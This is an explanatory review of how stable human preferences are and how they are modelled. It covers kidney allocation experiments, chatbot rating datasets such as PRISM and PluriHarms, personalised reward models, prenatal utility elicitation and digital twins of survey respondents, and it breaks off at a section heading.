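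The order of a person's answers gives some evidence of whether they vary at random. Suppose Hana chooses A six times and then B four times. If her answers varied at random, all 210 possible orders of six As and four Bs would be equally likely, so this order would have a probability of 1 in 210. Something about her has probably changed. A system that takes the majority answer would still choose A, while one that gives more weight to recent answers might choose B.

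However, a lasting change is not necessarily an improvement. Keswani and colleagues found that the participants with the most consistent answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a system should follow their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The researchers could not tell from the choices which explanation was right.

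The least stable participants kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case a system should ask them more questions before relying on any of their answers. Or they may have wanted to consider each case afresh because of what was at stake for the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow their current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies.

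Existing training methods usually build in one interpretation of a changed answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a probability, which varies by comparison, that the recorded preference has flipped. This makes sense if the flips are errors, but it could lead a system to discount a sincere change of mind. Methods that favour recent answers may instead treat a tired person's shortcuts as considered values.

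Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help with cases like the change of mind about working hours, but people's accounts of how they decide can also be inaccurate. At the end of the study, participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most consistent answers gave the ratings that matched their choices least well, apparently because they named more features than they used.

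### Imaginary patients

The choices in these studies were hypothetical, and most participants had no medical training. People may think harder, or apply different principles, when their decision determines whether a real patient lives or dies. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that medical professionals might also decide differently.

Experiments with electric shocks give mixed evidence on whether hypothetical moral choices predict real ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants could shock one mouse or let five others be shocked, not knowing that the shocks were fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants could let two people receive painful shocks or shock a third person instead, and their hypothetical answers predicted their choices moderately well.

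Participants in the experiment with human targets faced the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time. Most of those who switched did so to spread the harm fairly. A modeller who considered each decision separately would count these switches as instability, even though the participants were following a principle throughout. To represent their choices with a utility function, the modeller would have to include in each outcome who had already received a shock.

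## Whether ratings of chatbot answers express real preferences

The kidney studies repeated their questions, which made it possible to measure how often people changed their answers. Companies that train chatbots also rely on human judgements, but they usually record each rater's view of an answer only once. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings may not express a preference at all.

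### How ratings train a chatbot

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so if raters choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, A should score about 1.1 higher than B. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

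Some projects collect ratings on a scale instead. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with language models and rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. A slider can show how strong a preference is, but the researchers acknowledge that it takes more thought than a simple choice and adds noise.

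Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind these methods: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that averaging over raters who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers have already criticised the averaging, because people may disagree for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues focus on the first two assumptions, since no way of combining ratings will help if the ratings are not preferences.

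We cannot tell from choices alone whether raters are expressing real preferences. If 75% of raters choose answer A over answer B, they may all lean towards A, or half may always choose A while the other half choose at random. In both cases, the reward model learns to score A 1.1 higher than B.

### Answers from people without opinions

The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which analysed surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side as before, when 10 would have done so by chance. If some people never change sides and the rest answer at random, then 6 of the 20 have a steady opinion, and 7 of the other 14 repeat their earlier answer by luck.

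Converse had another reason to believe in such a sharp division. People's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their answers from 1958 did. If opinions had gradually drifted, the 1956 answers would have been worse predictors. The two-group model fitted almost perfectly the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted other questions slightly less well, perhaps because a few people had really changed their minds.

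To check whether the questions were badly written, Converse looked at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much steadier, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the subject.

Other researchers doubt that unstable answers show a lack of opinions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reanalysed the same surveys and argued that someone can have an attitude and still answer differently at different times. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most answers reflect whichever thoughts come to mind most easily at that moment, which would make the answers constructed preferences.

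In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) tested some of these explanations with new experiments. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. In most of the surveys, only a few other questions came between the repeats. Improving the wording of four questions made no significant difference.

In another experiment, Jenke and King told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and that nothing else was known about either candidate. They then asked them to vote in four contests between the two. About 45% did not vote consistently, although A was more likely to be better every time. Some may have misunderstood, but the results were similar when the researchers first checked that people had followed the instructions. People can therefore know which option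 is probably better for them and still not always choose it.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated the same answer more than once. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same message, were at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what they thought the ratings expressed:

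| Interpretation | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | An "answer" that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | 4 |
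| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

These figures don't mean that 57% of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed. It is also unclear how common such cases are, because one appendix reports 136 pairs of ratings of similar content that were at least 15 points apart, while another reports 24,138 at the same similarity threshold.

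The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the answer. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they cite this pattern as evidence that the raters were not merely inattentive. But the researchers considered the type of content when sorting, so the pattern results partly from their own method.

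Some of the scores may also have more ordinary explanations. PRISM showed people up to four answers to their opening message at once. Someone who rated the answers against one another could give the same greeting 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to a better one. Later in each conversation, people rated two answers from the same model together, so some of the 44 cases may be identical answers on the same screen. Different scores for those answers would reflect careless or noisy rating rather than a change over time.

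### A retest after three days

A planned retest avoids these problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small one from a study in which people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person, and the other did not. Participants chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

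Ten people returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% (34 of 46) when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The kidney studies also found that people were less consistent when a decision was close, but with so few comparisons here, the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Some of the changed judgments may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

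As with the kidney choices, a model can predict people's answers more often than people repeat them. Ignoring ties, people who gave their usual answer 80% of the time would agree with themselves in 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted their usual answer would be right 80% of the time. The researchers' own reward model predicted 73% of the clear preferences, which they describe as approaching the 74% agreement in the retest. By the same calculation, the highest accuracy a model could reach on those choices would be about 85%, so the reward model may have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

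### What "helpful" means to different raters

Retests can't show whether raters understand the question differently from one another. Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks a chatbot for help. One answer explains how to claim benefits, and another offers sympathy. Raters asked which answer is more helpful will choose the explanation if they take "helpful" to mean informative, and the sympathy if they take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater may make the same choice every time, and their ratings will then look perfectly reliable.

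Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. The remedy depends on why the raters disagree. If they want different things from a chatbot, developers could personalise its answers. If they only interpret "helpful" differently, developers should write better questions, such as which answer is more informative, which is more comforting and which the rater would rather receive. If the raters agree on all three, they disagreed only about what "helpful" means.

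Some evidence suggests that people can judge chatbot answers consistently and still disagree with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When a pair reappeared in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But agreement between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These were judgements of similarity rather than preferences, and the figures don't show whether the raters interpreted "meaning" differently.

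### Do similar requests deserve the same rating?

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed judgements of harm, which developers use to decide what a chatbot should refuse. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of requests with similar meanings. Of the seven pairs it found, they judged three to be equivalent and four to contain one request that was more harmful than the other.

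For the equivalent pairs, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For the other pairs, people rated the supposedly worse request more than 15 points below the milder one 8% of the time.

In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The 0 is hard to defend, but other people also rated the first request higher on average, at 80 compared with 65. They may have been reacting to superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or thought that someone who asks how to ignore alarms is more likely to mean harm.

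A pair of requests about finding weaknesses in an app is better evidence that ratings are unstable. The average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49), yet 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart. However, only one of the requests asked for "detailed steps", and some people may reasonably have thought that difference important.

Another reason for caution is that two similar requests in the dataset may be versions of the same request, written to differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and keeping at most two. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and that independent checks would strengthen the results.

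### Removing the inconsistent raters

Seven pairs are too few to score each rater, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised a broader measure. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy and child harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

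A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings does. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

However, careful raters can also have a high ratio. Suppose Maya gives five privacy requests scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a harmless question to a plan for stalking someone. If her ratings vary as much across other themes, her ratio will be about 1. Someone who gives all five requests 80 without reading them closely will have a ratio of 0. Li and colleagues chose requests to cover the full range of harm, so the ratio could be misleading for many raters.

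Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The effects seem smaller in their detailed results. The 13.2 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the two halves averaged 63 and 50, the overall mean would be 56.5, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only 6.5 points.

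The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7%). These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine the effects of removing each half in turn.

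Even 11% would matter to a developer, but the result does not show that filtering improves the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues see the less consistent raters as unstable and too permissive. But a careful rater who judges each request separately will give low harm ratings to harmless questions about dangerous subjects, while someone who reacts mainly to the subject will rate them all as harmful. The careful rater would then look more permissive and less consistent.

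Filtering could also exclude minorities. Li and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information, and found that it was partly related to who the raters were. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. Filtering might therefore not remove any particular social group, but it would remove more of the people with permissive views.

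### Weak preferences and biased noise

Ghafouri and colleagues do not recommend discarding every unstable rating. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. They also expect stable judgements when one answer is clearly better.

Raters with no preference do limited damage if they answer at random and there are enough of them, because they make the gap between the scores smaller but do not tend to reverse it. They can do more damage if they share a bias. Suppose 30% of raters have a real preference and all choose the shorter of two answers. The other 70% have no preference, but 80% of them choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. The longer answer then wins with 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the choices, and the reward model learns the opposite of the only real preference in the data.

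In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two features that best predicted people's choices were how many more headings an answer had and how much longer it was. This could mean that people really prefer long, well-organised answers, or that they use length as a shortcut when they have no strong view.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring how stable ratings are by repeating at least 5% of the items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would give a good estimate of stability for the raters as a group, but would be a poor basis for excluding individuals. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true rate of agreement with their own earlier ratings was 68% could easily score anywhere between about 50% and 90%, so developers could mistake them for someone answering at random. Letting raters answer "unsure" would avoid forcing them to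 give opinions they don't have.

If a chatbot trained on human ratings works well, that doesn't prove the ratings were good enough. Developers often judge how well a chatbot works by asking people to rate its answers. If those raters share the biases of the people whose ratings trained the chatbot, it will score well even where it has learned the wrong preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept, however, that errors in the training ratings may be harmless in ordinary use, or that reward models may learn the main patterns despite them.

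## Learning each user's preferences from a few dozen comparisons

Even if every rating of a chatbot's answers expressed a real preference, a reward model trained on all of them would describe an average user. Developers could train a separate model for each person, but one person supplies very little data. Users in PRISM, for example, had only about six conversations each. Researchers therefore try to use other people's ratings to infer the preferences a person hasn't revealed.

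### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of users always prefer a formal answer and 40% always prefer a casual one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices scores the formal answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. That gap describes someone who mildly prefers formal answers and picks the casual one 40% of the time, but no user in this group chooses that way. A chatbot trained to maximise the score would answer everyone formally.

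Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that the problem gets worse when answers differ in several ways. If users also split 60/40 over length and over directness, and the three tastes are independent, only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of users are in the majority on all three. A chatbot that always follows the majority gives the other 78% at least one thing they would not have chosen.

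### A database of other people's answers

Researchers who advise patients faced this problem long before chatbots. Prenatal tests for Down's syndrome carry some risk of miscarriage, so whether a pregnant woman should take one depends on how she values the possible outcomes. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) used techniques for sorting cases into types to learn such values in *Utility elicitation as a classification problem*. Chajewska and Koller (2013) went further in *Utilities as Random Variables*, a paper from 2000, and estimated how utilities vary across a population.

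The researchers described each outcome by five features, such as the type of test, the health of the fetus and whether the woman could have another child later. This gives 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could cover about ten an hour, so covering all 66 would take more than six hours. People who conducted such interviews also told the researchers that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

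The database held the answers of 51 women, each of whom had valued 22 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller assumed that the population consists of a few groups and that values within each group follow a bell curve. To estimate a new woman's utilities, they combined her own answers with the averages for the group she most resembled. With one group and one outcome, this comes to

estimate = (x/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

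where x is her answer, σ is the typical error in such an answer, μ is the average in the population, and τ is how much people typically differ from that average.

Suppose the average is 0.5, and σ and τ are both 0.2. If a woman called Ines answers 0.9, the estimate is 0.7, halfway between her answer and the average. If she gives four answers that average 0.9 and their errors are independent, the error in her average falls to 0.1 and the estimate rises to 0.82. Her answers about one outcome also shift the estimates for related ones, because someone who dreads one outcome that involves a miscarriage probably dreads other outcomes that involve one.

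If a woman's true value is the average, pulling her answer towards the database average halves the typical error of a single answer, from 0.2 to 0.1. If her true value is 0.9, it raises the error slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, because the pull adds more error than the reduction in noise removes. Chajewska and Koller suggested asking people with unusual answers extra questions, since fatigue or a misunderstanding could produce the same answers as unusual preferences.

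### A personal score made from shared components

Many recent methods for chatbots rest on the same idea. They score an answer for user u with a weighted sum:

r_u(answer) = w_u · f(answer) = w_u₁ × f₁(answer) + w_u₂ × f₂(answer) + …

All users share the same components f, and only the weights w_u differ from user to user. Suppose f₁ measures formality and f₂ measures brevity. Answer A scores 2 for formality and 1 for brevity, and answer B scores 0 and 2. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores higher overall by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry model gives an 80% chance that this user picks A. With the weights reversed, A scores lower by 0.4 and the chance is 40%. In practice, the program learns the components from all users' comparisons, and they may not match qualities we have names for.

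Reward models of this kind often represent each answer by 4,096 numbers, and 50 comparisons are too few to estimate a separate weight for each. With two components, there are only two weights to estimate per user, which takes far less data.

Two weights are still hard to estimate from a handful of choices, so it matters where the estimate starts. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, trained a starting point from which a small adjustment works well for most people. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, repeats four steps:

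1. Give a user the shared starting weights.
2. Adjust the weights slightly to fit a tenth of that user's training comparisons.
3. Test the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. Change the starting weights and the components so that such tests would go better, with more emphasis on users who had large errors.

A new user then gets the final starting weights, adjusted in the same way to fit the few comparisons they have made. When Cai and colleagues dropped this procedure and fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the 64.4% of a single shared model. A badly estimated personal model can therefore predict people's preferences less accurately than a shared one.

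A program could also keep track of how unsure it is about each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents a user's preferences as a range of possibilities that narrows as comparisons accumulate. When the range is wide, the predicted probabilities move closer to 50%. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often they came true was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a shared model. An assistant could use this uncertainty to decide when to ask users what they want.

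### Making extra data from what is already there

Comparisons are scarce, but a language model can write as many answers as needed. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pool of unrated answers. It uses a partly trained model of each user to predict which answers that user would like, then adds the confident predictions to that user's training data, where an answer can be marked as liked even if it is marked as disliked for someone else.

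The main technical difficulty is that comparisons determine only the difference in score between two answers to the same question. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one question, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the rejected answer to the first question scores far higher than the preferred answer to the second, so no single cut-off separates liked answers from disliked ones. Xu and colleagues push the average score of each pair towards zero. If both pairs become 0.5 and −0.5, a cut-off at 0 works for both. For each user, the program then fits a curve that converts scores into the probability that the user would prefer an answer. It labels the answers with a very high or low probability, ignores the rest, retrains the model from scratch and repeats these steps.

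The extra labels can help the model make better use of the user's comparisons, but they add no new information from the user. If those comparisons gave a mistaken picture of the user, the model's confident guesses would reinforce the mistake.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses samples of people's writing to make artificial comparisons. For each author, it treats other texts by the same person as preferred and texts by different people as rejected, along with some variants written by a language model. This produced about 17,200 training examples from 63 authors. The method works only if people prefer answers that resemble their own writing. That is plausible for a program that drafts someone's emails, but a person who writes terse emails may still want long explanations.

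### How much accuracy improves

Researchers usually test personal reward models on comparisons held back from training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reddit TLDR, a common dataset, contains judgements about which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. The table gives results for several datasets.

| Study | Dataset | Training data per user | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
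| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | A few conversations | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | A few conversations | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | 100 comparisons (50 for new users) | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | 150 comparisons | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit TLDR | 100 comparisons | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 25 comparisons | 80.3% | 83.0% |

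Most of the gains are one to three percentage points, and some are smaller than they look. Cai and colleagues' best version is built on a newer reward model than their shared model is. When built on the older one, it was 64.9% accurate on PRISM, a gain of half a percentage point, or one more correct prediction in 200.

The one large gain, 7.5 points on Reddit TLDR, seems to be due in large part to a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' shared model scored slightly below a general-purpose reward model that scored 64.5% without training on these users, and far below Cai and colleagues' shared model. When Xu and colleagues ran Meta Reward Modeling themselves, it reached 70.0%, only 0.7 points below their own method.

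Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, since raters often disagree with their own earlier ratings. But extra data made surprisingly little difference. When Cai and colleagues increased the training data on Reddit TLDR from 100 to 150 comparisons per user, accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 69.7%. A model with two weights per user is so simple that it needs few comparisons and soon stops improving with more. Adding more components did not noticeably help either.

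This could mean that the judgements of the 40 people in the dataset differ in little else. They were annotators assessing summaries of other people's posts, so they had less reason to apply personal tastes than someone reading a summary for their own use. Or it could mean that detecting subtler differences takes thousands of comparisons per person. Each annotator supplied about 3,750, but all three groups of researchers who used this dataset trained on at most 150 per person, which is closer to what a real user might provide.

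### Tests built around one person's criteria

The gains on ordinary comparisons may be small because people often agree. If one answer contains a mistake, nearly everyone prefers the other. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test in which only personal preference matters. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of criteria for what that user would want from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to follow the criteria and another to ignore them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria, giving average scores of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 to those written to follow them and about 1.5 to the others.

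The best of 17 general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The models knew nothing about the user in this test, but they could still beat chance because the criteria partly overlap with what most people want, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators also rated the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the right answers. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

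Giving the models the user's past questions lowered their accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate program to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria. Giving the models this list brought accuracy back to its earlier level and often above it. With the true criteria, accuracy was almost perfect. The models could therefore apply a person's criteria when given them, but had trouble inferring them from the person's history.

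*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also argues that the hard part is knowing what the user wants. In its analysis, a language model's candidate answers already included some that suited the user well, but general reward models seldom picked them.

In Personalized RewardBench, users did not choose between the answers, so a high score shows only that a model can match a list of criteria. Outside judges may be a poor substitute for the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about which personalised answers were good, and that reward models trained on human ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings.

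### When differences between users help

Differences between users are the reason to personalise, and up to a point they also make it easier. Suppose every user in the training data gives formality and brevity equal weight. Answer A scores 2 for formality and 0 for brevity, and answer B scores 0 and 2. These users are indifferent between A and B, so a program that infers the scores from their choices could just as well give both answers 1 for each component. It may then rate the answers equally for a new user who cares only about brevity, although that user would strongly prefer B. If some of the earlier users had cared more about brevity than formality, they would have preferred B too, and the equal scores would not have fitted their choices.

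Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, formalizes this idea for a system that keeps learning from a fixed set of users. Together, the users' weights must cover every direction in the space of components that can change which answer is best for someone. Kang proves that when they do, a simple program that always acts on its current best estimates keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When they don't, the regret of every program in a broad class keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

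The proof assumes that each user's preferences are exactly a weighted sum of shared components, and that every user's best answer beats the next best by a clear margin. The result is also about the long run, whereas a PRISM user may provide only three conversations. Kang notes that the evidence on personal models is mixed, and cites a study in which shared models often did as well or better.

A model that covers more kinds of people needs more components, groups or weights, which makes it harder to learn from little data. In Chajewska and Koller's tests on simulated people, their program needed at most 750 people to recover the structure of a single group's utility functions. With two groups, it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to get the structure right or nearly right. Their real database of 51 women was far too small to recover the structure this way, although the model that fitted it best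 had three groups.

A personal model can also help more when users' preferences differ more. Lee and colleagues tested this with simulated users, varying how similar their preferences were. The personal model beat the shared one by 1.9 points when users were similar (96.6% against 94.7%) and by 4.9 points when they were very different (95.3% against 90.4%).

### People unlike the others

The model tends to be less accurate for someone with unusual preferences. Borrowing from other users pulls the estimate of their preferences towards the average, as it did for Ines. If they care about something that few others care about, the model may have no component for it, and then it can't represent that preference however many comparisons they make. Training also usually minimises the average error, and a few unusual people contribute little to that average.

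Cai and colleagues report that their model was right only about 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. This is partly due to chance. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. Reddit TLDR gives better evidence because each annotator there had almost 2,000 test comparisons, so chance matters little. On that dataset, the accuracy of other personal models still dropped sharply for the worst-served annotators. Some of those annotators may have been inconsistent rather than unusual, in which case no model could have predicted them well.

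Emphasizing badly served users more in training raised accuracy for the worst tenth of new PRISM users only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. Concentrating each round of training on the hardest tenth of users, instead of the hardest half, made results worse overall and did not help that tenth.

### What limits the data on each person

Every comparison takes the user's time. Participants in the larger kidney study took about 22 minutes to answer 60 questions, and reading two long chatbot answers takes longer than reading two short patient profiles. Few people would spend half an hour training an assistant before using it. Gârbacea notes that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements. For a chatbot with a billion users, that would be less than one judgement per thousand users. Pressing people to answer more questions can also lower the quality of their answers,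 as the interviewers in the prenatal study found.

A second constraint is privacy. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer people's political views, health, finances or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences about style and content. A user who realises this may refuse to give ratings or may rate some answers dishonestly. People whose preferences would embarrass or endanger them have the most reason to hold back, so the shared database may contain the least data about the people whom an average describes worst.

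Technical protections don't fully solve this. Gârbacea recommends differential privacy and letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them. Differential privacy typically adds noise so that no one person's data can change the result much, which also limits how much a shared model can learn from a person who is unlike everyone else. Giving users control over the inferences avoids that drawback but takes more of their time.

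### Asking fewer and better questions

Gârbacea nevertheless calls the shortage of data "a design problem with tractable solutions", arguing that programs don't need a complete record of each person's preferences because they can adapt from a few examples, reuse existing surveys and choose their questions well. As evidence that personalisation helps, Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a collection of tasks that includes writing text in a user's style.

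Those gains are much larger than the ones on PRISM and Reddit TLDR, but a person's past writing is direct evidence of how they write and weaker evidence of which answer they would rather receive. The optimism still seems reasonable for the style of a chatbot's answers, since a user who wants short replies can ask for them. Preferences that people can't easily state, or that differ from one subject to the next, are harder.

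The strongest evidence is for choosing questions well. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that asks a question only if the answer might change its recommendation. Suppose Ines must choose between a treatment worth 0.6 to everyone and a second treatment whose value to her, judging by the database, is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The second is worth 0.5 on average, so the program would recommend the first if it didn't ask her anything.

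The program could ask whether the second treatment is worth more than 0.6 to her. The chance that she says yes is one in three, and the treatment is then worth 0.7 on average. The expected result of asking is 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.633, so the question is worth 0.033. Asking whether the treatment is worth more than 0.3 would be worth nothing, because even after a yes, the second treatment would be worth only 0.55 on average and the program would still recommend the first.

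For each question, the program asks the person to choose once between an outcome and a gamble, instead of repeating the gamble with different odds until the person is indifferent. After every answer, it updates its estimates and picks the next question. It stops when the expected loss of utility from following its current advice falls below a set limit.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the 51 women's recorded answers, building the database from four fifths of the women and treating the rest as new patients. The program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a looser limit, depending on the mother's assumed age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. The questions were usually far from the point of indifference, which makes them easier to answer than the close decisions that active learning tends to select in the kidney task.

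With the looser limit, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.28. The stricter limit required a few more questions but cut the largest loss to 0.087, which gave much better protection to the women whom the database described poorly.

These results depend on knowing which decision the person faces. The program learned enough about each woman to advise her about prenatal tests, and could ignore any value that didn't affect that choice. An assistant that has to help with any decision has no fixed list of options to work from. The program also relies on other people's answers to decide what is worth asking. If nobody in the database valued the second treatment above 0.6, it would not ask Ines about it, even if she valued it at 0.8.

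## Predicting a known person's answers to new questions and tasks

Personal reward models rely heavily on other users' data because each user supplies so little. Some researchers have instead collected hours of answers from each person. They build a "digital twin" by giving one person's answers to a language model and asking it to respond to new questions as that person would. If people apply the same values in every situation, a twin given enough of a person's answers should be able to predict what that person will say or do in situations the answers don't cover.

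### Hours of answers from each person

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves. Each person spent about 2.4 hours on roughly 500 questions, including 279 about personality, 85 testing cognitive abilities and 34 about economic preferences such as patience and attitude to risk. The rest covered demographics, well-known experiments on biases, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the bias experiments and the purchase questions. The researchers left both out of the twins' records so that they could test the twins on them.

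They scored each answer with this formula:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. When the researchers compared people's repeated answers with their original ones in the same way, the average was 0.817. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.717, or about 88% of that benchmark, according to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

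For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024), an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and each person's AI twin received the transcript. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the twins' accuracy as a percentage of how accurately people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the twins scored 83%, or 86% when they were also given survey answers. Twins given only demographic information scored 74%. On economic games, which are less like an interview, the figure was 66%.

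Accuracy measured as a share of people's consistency with their own earlier answers can look impressive partly because guessing also scores well. If random answers score 0.63 on a set of questions and people repeat their own answers with an accuracy of 0.82, a random guesser reaches 77% of the benchmark. The score also depends on how much the test questions overlap with the person's record. A digital twin given someone's account of their religious upbringing can predict how often they go to church without understanding them deeply.

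### Nineteen new studies with the same people

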